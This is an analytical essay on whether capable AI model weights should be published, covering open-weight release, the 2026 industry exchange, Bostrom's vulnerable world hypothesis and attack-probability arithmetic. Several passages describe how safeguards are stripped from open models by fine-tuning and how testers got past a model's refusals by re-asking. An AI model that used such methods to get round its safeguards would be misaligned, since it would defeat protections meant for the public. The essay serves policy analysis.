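# Spreading AI Widely or Controlling It Centrally: Open Weights, Tyranny and the Vulnerable World

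## What open-weight models are and what the dispute is about

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor what they do and cut off their access. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the most capable models should be open or closed. Some want developers to publish capable models so that no government or company can use AI to rule everyone else. Others argue that once a dangerous enough capability is available to everyone, a few people will use it to kill many, and that only surveillance or central control can prevent this. The second position draws heavily on philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that at some level of technology civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless policing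 and global governance become far stronger.

### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model is a very long calculation that turns one piece of text into another. The numbers in that calculation are called parameters, or weights. Developers start with arbitrary values and adjust them using a large amount of text until the outputs become useful. This process, called training, is the expensive part. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone with a copy has the model without having paid to train it.

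To run a model on one's own hardware is to load those files onto a computer that one owns or rents. Questions and answers then never pass through the developer's machines. The largest models need specialised servers, though smaller ones follow quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research organisation that measures AI progress, includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. (The frontier, here and below, means the most capable models in existence at a given date.)

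Fine-tuning is a short second round of training on data that the user chooses. It changes the model's behavior by adjusting its weights, and it takes far less computing power than the first round. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. The same procedure can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

"Open source" is a stricter label than "open weight", although newspapers and politicians use the two interchangeably. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls a model open source only if it meets the ten criteria long applied to open-source software. It cites Meta's Llama 2 as a model with public weights whose licence did not meet them. Many developers who publish weights also withhold the training data or the code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it, and have trouble finding out why it behaves as it does. These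 differences are secondary in the dispute about tyranny and mass killing, because the weights alone are enough to give someone the model's capabilities. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google, sell access to closed models and have also published open-weight ones (gpt-oss and Gemma).

### What a release changes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's body for testing AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what a developer can do with a closed model: detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as people find ways round them, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses all of these abilities.

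A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can switch the model off the same day. Once other people have copied an open model's files, the company can do little more than delete its own download page. As CSET puts it, "Once opened, a model cannot later be closed." The developer also cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's machine, and this already harms children. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that people who generate sexual images of children prefer open models because they can work offline on their own devices, where there is almost no chance of detection.

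Safeguards last only a little longer. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can train the refusals away. Casper told his audience to search Hugging Face, the main public library of models, for "uncensored" and "abliterated", words people use to label versions they have stripped of safeguards. The search returned some 7,000 models. That number is evidence that safeguards are easy to remove, but it is poor evidence of harm, since nobody knows what people use most of those models for. Researchers have tried to train refusals that survive tampering, and by Casper's account the best of these methods withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, perhaps a couple of hundred, which is very little. Often an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model at all. When AISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, it occasionally refused,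 and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

An open release is permanent, which makes it dangerous but also gives it most of its value to the people who want it. AISI lists among the benefits that users can host an open model privately, sending no data back to the provider, and can build on it knowing that no provider will alter or retire it. Because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, an opposition newspaper can rely on its model, but the police also cannot take one back from a poisoner. Any proposal to make open models revocable has to give up some of that reliability.

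### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models lag behind closed models by months, and how many depends on the test. The dispute would have no practical importance if they lagged by ten years or if they led.

The most careful general estimate of how far open-weight models lag comes from Epoch AI, which combines many standard tests into a single index of capability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch used a generous rule, under which an open model had caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resampled scores used to represent uncertainty. If the open model's best-estimate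 score has to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also gives two reasons to think the real gap is wider. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, probably because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories sometimes do not release their strongest models.

The more recent *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and counted back from December 3, 2026. The best open model that day, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its developer released the weights on November 4. A lag measured this way grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so any single figure depends on the date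 of measurement.

Government testers see a somewhat larger gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as a closed OpenAI model from the previous December. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. On hacking, which matters more here than general ability, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, lagged by six to seven months.

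In the 2026 measurements, the gap ranges from about three months to about eight. It is hard to say whether it will stay there. Most of the strongest open models come from a handful of Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that tighter American rules on renting out chips, together with new defences against copying, could lengthen their lag to nine months. Those companies could also stop publishing their models. But if they carry on as they have, anything dangerous that a closed model can do today will be available to anyone, with no working safeguards, in well under a year.

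### Two fears

Both of the following cases are imaginary, and each is the sort of thing that one side has in mind.

In the first, three companies own all the most capable AI models, and a country's offices, courts, newsrooms and police depend on them. A president who does not intend to leave at the end of his term orders the companies to hand over the conversations of opposition organisers and then close their accounts. He uses the same models to read everyone's messages, a job that would once have needed many thousands of officials, some of whom would have refused. His opponents cannot get a comparable system elsewhere. If someone had published the weights, they would at least have a copy. The computer scientist Yann LeCun raised a milder version of this concern in a statement that CSET reprints. He argued that proprietary systems which will soon "mediate everyone's digital diet" are a greater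 danger in the short term than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones.

In the second case, a man with some laboratory training wants to kill as many people as he can. He downloads a model and trains it to stop refusing requests. The model then helps him turn a virus into a weapon and corrects his mistakes. The developer never sees the conversation, and if it later learns of the danger, it cannot fix his copy or anyone else's.

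The obvious remedy for each case makes the other more likely. Withholding the model in the second case works only if every developer able to build one like it, in every country, does the same, and somebody would need the power to find and stop those who did not. Whoever held that power would also decide who may use the strongest AI, which is very close to what the president in the first case wanted. Publishing the weights to protect the opposition also makes them available to the poisoner, because a public release can't exclude him. A person can find both fears reasonable and still have to choose which risk to run, or look for some arrangement in between.

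### The exchange of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, American technology companies began to argue about this publicly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the argument to the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

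On July 24 a large part of the industry answered with an open letter led by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatory companies. Most of their arguments are economic. They say open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models, hold prices down, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also warn that leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" would create single points of failure. This is the closest they come to the fear of tyranny, and they frame it as a matter of competition policy. They add that closed models are not automatically safe, since outsiders can break into them and may be unable to see when they fail.

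They also concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more people looking for flaws will find more of them. This argument about attack and defence needs its own evidence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had not signed. He replied three days later and conceded more than his critics had expected. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists, because they are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for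 at least some uses and give customers more control.

Amodei also fears tyranny. He worries most that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks open weights have nothing to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and secret police. He wants to keep advanced chips from such governments and stop industrial-scale distillation. But people who want open release as a check on power fear whoever controls the strongest models, including an elected government or an American company, and export controls on chips do not address that fear.

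Misuse by individuals is second on his list, and on this he disagrees outright with the letter. He thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In his example from biology, a capable model might let someone quickly weaponize a pandemic virus with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well. He wants safety tests to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

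Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia and AMD, which signed, sell chips to anyone who runs a model, and several other signatories rent out machines on which customers run open models. Many of the rest buy AI and would like it cheaper. The signatories also defended distillation as a legitimate technique, which suits companies that want to train their models on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic makes its money selling access to closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. According to Axios, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei granted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.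 He does support chip controls and action against distillation, which would also slow his Chinese competitors.

None of this does much to show who is right. Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's two largest rivals in closed models, have much the same reason to dislike competition from free models, and they signed the letter after first holding back.

Neither side wants a general ban, so the disagreement is about timing and the burden of proof. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. Amodei wants models tested before their weights are published. The signatories' rule would be sensible for most products, because a company can recall a product that turns out to hurt people. But nobody can recall published weights, so if the first demonstration of harm is an epidemic, the protections will come too late to help. Amodei's rule has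 a drawback that he says little about. A mandatory test is effective only if models that fail it stay unpublished, which amounts to a ban on those models. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. Some authority would then have to decide, for every country, which models the public may have.

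## Bostrom's argument that a vulnerable world needs surveillance and global governance

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known case for an authority with that kind of reach. Bostrom wrote about technology in general and mentioned AI only a handful of times, but his argument applies both to the poisoner with a downloaded model and to the demand that somebody be able to stop every such person in every country.

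### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are inventions that do good, and grey ones do moderate harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls so far, none of them black. He attributes this to luck, since nobody has been choosing with much care.

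Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he convinced the American president to ban research in nuclear physics, expelled doctoral students would try to guess the secret, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would discover it independently.

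In the optimistic version of the scenario, after the first few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informers and execute people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down, and the destruction may end only when nobody is left who can build a bomb. The scenario differs from real history in only one fact of physics, and in 1933 nobody knew which version of that fact was true.

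### The hypothesis and its terms

Stated in full, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is roughly the world as it is, and he defines it by three features:

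- States have limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping illegal acts before they happen with near-perfect reliability. They cannot do this even for acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary as widely as they do among real people. Many actors want money, power or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

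Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today and, as a share of population, more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He chose this threshold rather than extinction because he wanted the point at which the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to very drastic remedies.

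This definition leaves out most of what advocates of open release fear. A worldwide dictatorship that kept its subjects alive and its economy growing would not count as devastation, however long it lasted. Bostrom does mention a variant of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent blighting of humanity's future. Entrenched tyranny (oppressive rule that its subjects and rivals can no longer remove) might qualify under that variant. But in his main argument he measures devastation by deaths and lost output, so anyone who applies it to AI has to add the danger of tyranny separately.

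### Four types of vulnerability, and where AI fits

In a Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could make a germ in that time that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

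In Type-2a, or "safe first strike", powerful actors are able to cause mass destruction and have a reason to do it. From the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because their submarines were hard to find. If someone had invented an easy way to track submarines, the side that struck first might have come through relatively unharmed, and each side would have feared that the other was about to strike. In Type-2b, or "worse global warming", many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. The example is a climate so sensitive that normal emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three.

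Type-0 covers accidents that even well-coordinated and reasonably careful people would cause. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

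Widely held AI could create a Type-1 vulnerability if a model enabled ordinary people to make a pandemic virus. It could also create a Type-2b vulnerability, for instance by making crime much easier to scale up, which Bostrom mentions as a possible effect of some future invention. AI held by a few fits Type-2a, and Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could give states a strong reason to attack. In a footnote he describes a race to build machine superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to a competitor willing to take more risk. A Type-0 vulnerability could arise either way, because a model can have a hidden flaw no matter who holds it.

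Bostrom comes closest to addressing the fear of tyranny in another footnote. A regime with a centralized AI police force could put down any revolt, he writes, and if robots had replaced its workers, it could kill much of its own population without wrecking the economy. He adds that the ruler of such a regime, who would already be secure and rich, would have less reason to kill anybody. That may be right, but it would hardly reassure the people living under him, and Bostrom includes the case in his typology only because of the deaths.

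### The argument by elimination

The hypothesis is conditional, so Bostrom considers four ways to change its conditions. Humanity could restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

Bostrom quickly dismisses a general halt to technological development, because inventive activity would have to stop nearly everywhere and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing particular dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones, but this only delays the danger where attack keeps its advantage over defence.

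Changing motives fails because even halving the apocalyptic residual would, by Bostrom's estimate, cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as roughly equally likely. There are about four such steps between a million people and everyone alive. Halving the number of attackers offsets about three tenths of a step, so it would make the difference between survival and devastation in roughly one case in thirteen.

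By the same arithmetic, ordinary policing would not help much, even if it were good. A force that stopped nine attackers out of ten would gain one step, and would prevent devastation in only about a quarter of the cases. Anyone who argues from this kind of uncertainty therefore has to call for near-perfect policing.

Bostrom is more hopeful about remedies that target people's motives when few people hold the dangerous power. Making two or three governments more peaceable could defuse a "safe first strike", and screening the staff of a few laboratories could help while only experts can use a new technique. Both remedies depend on the capability staying in few hands.

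He also considers narrower measures. Secrecy fails because discoveries leak and other people make them independently. Deterrence does not stop someone who is willing to die, and one cautious laboratory cannot make the others cautious. Restricting access to materials and equipment works well against some threats, and Bostrom recommends it for biology. A few closely monitored companies would sell DNA synthesis as a service, and the public could not buy the machines. Closed AI models work the same way, because the public can use them but cannot obtain the weights.

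Governments can't restrict a dangerous thing once it is everywhere, as glass and batteries are. Publishing the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would make the model permanently impossible to restrict. Governments could still control the other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA, but if those were also easy to get, they would have few options left besides surveillance. An open release meant to protect citizens from an intrusive state could therefore give that state its best argument for monitoring them.

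That leaves policing and global governance, and Bostrom thinks some vulnerabilities would require both. If one release could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that declines to monitor its citizens endangers all the others, even if its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Domestic policing does little about a "safe first strike", where governments themselves are the danger, so some body must be able to constrain them. The hypothesis doesn't require that body to be legitimate, so a superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would suffice.

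Bostrom doubts there would be time to prepare if governments waited until a black ball was in sight. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill, but a reliable surveillance system takes years to build. Governments have also had decades to remove the danger of nuclear war, which every side acknowledged, and have managed only limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby, which has dangers of its own.

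### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

To show what sufficient policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.

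He suggests that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world population for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That is true only if world GDP per head exceeds $14,000. In 2019 it was a little over $11,000 at market exchange rates, so the cost would be about 1.2 per cent of GDP. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, it was somewhere above $17,000, so the cost would be about 0.8 per cent. Market rates are probably the better guide for cameras and data centres, whose prices vary little between countries, while purchasing power parity is probably better for the officers' wages.

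The choice of measure matters less than the figure of $140 per person, which Bostrom assumes without adding up what the tags, data links and officers would cost. If an officer cost $14,000 a year, the whole budget would cover one officer per hundred people and no equipment, so almost all the monitoring would have to be automated. Still, anyone who believed the alternative was a billion deaths would hardly object to paying twice as much. Bostrom also thinks the system would probably save money overall by preventing ordinary crime.

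Bostrom does not claim that anyone should build this. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that the possibility gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and he does not judge whether they do. Some critics have argued against a stronger claim than he made. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, by Maxwell Tabarrok, treated the surveillance state as "Bostrom's plan". When a reader objected, Tabarrok conceded that some of his language had been sloppy.

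### Doubts about the urn

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making small groups more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), his reply to Bostrom, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, hacking or anything else on the usual list. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and the nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar, and heavy weapons need large support teams.

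This is a good answer to people who say that the danger is visibly growing. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, who worries about a sudden draw from the urn that no earlier trend would reveal. Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well. Speaking "as an expert in explosives", Leahy predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, but his experience with explosives was no guide to fission.

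Lethality per dollar is also a poor guide to how dangerous something is if people can copy it. A commenter under Hanson's post pointed out that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay to make it. Similarly, someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't pay to train it.

Hanson's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that reasoning from very unlikely disasters leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every extreme scenario that would justify more government, there may be another that would justify less. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, on the grounds that they are already well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for novel benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for novel harms. Bostrom's defence is that he set out to supply one consideration and left others to weigh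 it against the rest. That is fair for a paper, but a government deciding whether to adopt these measures would have to weigh the harms as well as the benefits.

Nielsen thinks evidence can't settle Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual sense, because it covers all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely even in a semi-anarchic world. He observes that most technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. One argument for the friendly view is that if a simple process could wreck the world, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that very few of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, and that someone who understands the chemistry can make a dangerous one directly.

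He illustrates this with an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Fire is unknown there, and its inhabitants would think a planet-wide blaze absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, after which anyone could start one. Nielsen has only roughly checked whether the chemistry works. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without looking it, but it doesn't show how common such worlds are. This makes the argument hard to act on, because Bostrom says the strength of his reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and nobody has a good way to estimate that probability.

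Tabarrok objects to the elimination argument that technologies can be antidotes to one another, so how dangerous a new technology is depends on which others already exist. Vaccines or better protective equipment might blunt bioterrorism without any surveillance, and faster progress in all technologies would shorten the wait for an antidote. This works if every dangerous technology has an antidote and a world with all possible technologies would be safe, but he assumes both. Bostrom leaves open the possibility that destruction will always have the advantage over defence, and says there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons. Even where an antidote exists, it may come too late, as in Amodei's example of the pandemic virus. Whether an antidote exists and would arrive in time has to be settled separately for each technology.

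The astronomer Milan Ćirković objected in *Global Policy*, the journal that had published Bostrom's paper, that the urn makes invention look far too random. His paper, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He says that a modern car baffles its owner, but a mechanic has a good enough mental map to find the fault. But mechanics learned their map from cars that had already broken down. A map of future technologies would also help someone looking for a black ball. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself create dangerous information, and Ćirković does not address this. Even with a perfect map, every country would have to leave the marked balls in the urn, which would still require global governance.

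### Doubts about the apocalyptic residual

Other critics accept that a technology might be dangerous enough to devastate civilization but doubt that many people would use it that way. Most terrorists have goals other than ending the world, and governments can bargain with at least some of them. Cults that want everyone dead are rarer and, on this view, likely to be less capable. People have had the means to do terrible things for some time, but nothing on this scale has happened.

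Such people exist, at least in small numbers. Bostrom points to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and to al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and in his view would likely have used them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists others who might want to destroy the world, including fanatics who believe it must be destroyed to be saved, ecoterrorists who think human extinction would save the biosphere, and killers who want as many people as possible to die with them. It also includes negative utilitarians, who care above all about preventing suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart observed in 1958 that their view seems to recommend a "world-exploder", since nobody would be left to suffer. But Smart was pointing out a problem with the theory, and the list of possible motives doesn't show how many people have them.

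Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. That would be over 8,000 people, and he cites no survey for it. If his estimate is a hundred times too high, there are still about 80. Civilization would probably survive them in the "easy nukes" case, because destroying it would take hundreds of people who each destroy a city. But if releasing a virus once is enough, 80 people are far too many. Doubt about his estimate is therefore a good objection to some Type-1 scenarios but nearly worthless against the biological one, which opponents of open release usually have in mind.

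Ćirković thinks the size of the apocalyptic residual can change, and that surveillance might increase it. His example is Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Red Guards beat the father of Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, to death. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that a significant fraction of the residual is radicalized by totalitarianism, so creeping surveillance would create more of the people it is supposed to catch. A novel is weak evidence for this, and he calls for further research. Bostrom could reply that a larger residual does no harm once policing is nearly perfect. But a state would take years to reach that point, and in the meantime its surveillance might be harsh enough to make enemies but too patchy to stop them.

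The critics' point about competence bears more directly on AI. *Who shapes global risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, distinguishes the wish to cause a catastrophe from the capacity to do so, and considers what happens when one person has both. So far, few people have. Bostrom avoids this objection by defining a Type-1 technology as one that takes little skill to use. Whether an open-weight model could supply the missing skill is an empirical question.

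## Why attacks depend on the worst user and resistance to tyranny on many users

A model that gave novices the skill to attack would also help its other users, including people who want to resist a tyrant, but the two effects grow differently as more people gain access. One successful attacker can start an epidemic however well everyone else behaves, but resisting a tyrant usually takes many people. A single newspaper with a good model, for example, can't usually stop a president from staying in office.

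### Weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits everyone in a community, whether or not they helped provide it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount provided is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as the largest.

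His example of a weakest link, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so the least careful inhabitant determines how well everyone is protected. A vaccine is closer to a best shot, because once one laboratory has a formula that works, the others' failures do no harm.

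A weakest-link harm occurs if even one of many actors misbehaves. Mass-casualty attacks come close to this case. If a model can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, a million well-behaved users don't make up for one who uses it to kill. The fit is looser in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, where devastation takes hundreds of people setting off bombs, so safety depends on the worst few hundred people. Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to his earlier paper of the same title allows for such cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight.

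Hirshleifer concluded that people skimp less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because an islander who neglects his dyke floods himself too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on volunteers and found strong support for it. But the reasoning depends on everyone on Anarchia wanting to stay dry, and members of the apocalyptic residual want the flood. A more relevant result comes from Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, in which some agents find effort harder than others. As the number of agents grows, a system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable, but a weakest-link system becomes less reliable because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who will hardly try.

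Brooks objects that people don't have to depend on the weakest link. An islander who distrusts his neighbour can build a dyke round all of his own land. On Brooks's square island, split between two people, he would have to build the equivalent of three sides instead of two, which costs more but works whatever the neighbour does. Vaccines, masks and filtered air can protect people from a germ in the same way, and the better they work, the less everyone's safety depends on the worst user.

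### The chance of at least one attack

Let N be the number of people able to attack, and q the chance that any one of them succeeds in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not succeed is 1 − q. If people act independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is 1 − q multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one successful attack in the year is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

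Suppose, for illustration, that q is one in a million. With 10,000 able people, P is about 1 per cent. With 100,000 it is a little under 10 per cent, and with a million it is about 63 per cent. The last figure is below 100 per cent because some years would bring two or more attacks and others none. The risk grows almost in proportion to N while it is small, then levels off as it approaches certainty. Even a 1 per cent annual risk adds up to about 63 per cent over a century.

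q depends on whether a person wants to kill on this scale, makes the attempt, avoids arrest and gets the science right. Few people so far have had both the motive and the skill. Virologists have trained for years, have careers to lose and work beside colleagues who might notice something. If their q is one in a hundred million, 10,000 of them create a risk of only one in 10,000 a year.

That might explain why nobody has caused such a disaster yet, but it wouldn't show that wide access is safe, because the next 990,000 people to gain the ability would not have gone through the same training or selection. If their q is one in a million, the yearly risk rises to about 63 per cent. But novices may fail far more often than virologists, even with a model's help. If their q is also one in a hundred million, the total risk is only 1 per cent. N and q are also not independent, because people who already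 want to attack have the strongest reason to acquire the ability.

The formula is also wrong if attempts succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that novices can get past some difficult step in the laboratory, and that q is one in 100,000 if they can and zero if they can't. The average q is still one in a million, but with a million able people, the chance of an attack in the first year falls from 63 per cent to about 10, because nine times in ten every attempt fails. If novices can get past the step, an attack is almost certain every year.

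Attacks would also cluster because people would imitate them. Bostrom suggests that after one nuclear attack in the "easy nukes" world, the idea would be familiar everywhere. For a given average number of attacks, clustering leaves more years with no attack, which lowers the danger if a single attack is enough to devastate civilization. Clustering raises the danger if devastation takes hundreds of attacks.

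### Sotos's model of how long civilizations last

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to ask how long a civilization survives once many of its members can end it. He wanted partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. He assumed that N and q stay constant, that people act independently, and that the first attempt always succeeds. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − q)^(Ny). Setting this to one half gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(N × q) years. With 10,000 able people and a q of one in ten million, the median is 700 years, but the chance of ruin reaches 1 per cent after ten years.

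To estimate N roughly, Sotos counted the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He assumes these people have hands-on skills that some future technique might make dangerous, and grants that far fewer engineer organisms today. He has no comparable source for q, so he tries round numbers. Because the lifetime depends on N multiplied by q, a tenfold error in q changes the answer tenfold, even if N is accurate.

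Sotos also finds that if N grows by 1 per cent a year, a median lifetime of 600 years falls to about 190. An open-weight model could spread an ability much faster. By the same equation, if N doubled every year, a median of 700 years would fall to about nine.

He is wrong to say that letting q vary around its average would only shorten the lifetimes, which would make his gloomy figures a best case. Differences between people do shorten them, though only slightly when every individual's chance is small. But uncertainty about something they all share, like the difficult laboratory step, makes survival more likely than the average q suggests.

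Sotos estimates that about two people can end civilization today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifetime of 1,000 years, the chance that each leader ends it in a given year could be no higher than 0.035 per cent. Limiting this ability to a few people therefore does not guarantee safety. Two leaders with a 1 per cent chance each create twice the yearly risk of 10,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each. Restricting access to a dangerous model reduces the number of people who could use it to end civilization, but rulers and generals have reasons to use it that most people lack, such as fear of a rival state.

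### Why halving the number of attackers may do little

Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent seems to conflict with the attack formula. If 10,000 people can attack and q is one in a million, halving the share who are willing halves the risk, from 1 per cent to half a per cent. If a million people can attack, the same change lowers the risk from 63 to 39 per cent. With ten million, the risk stays above 99 per cent.

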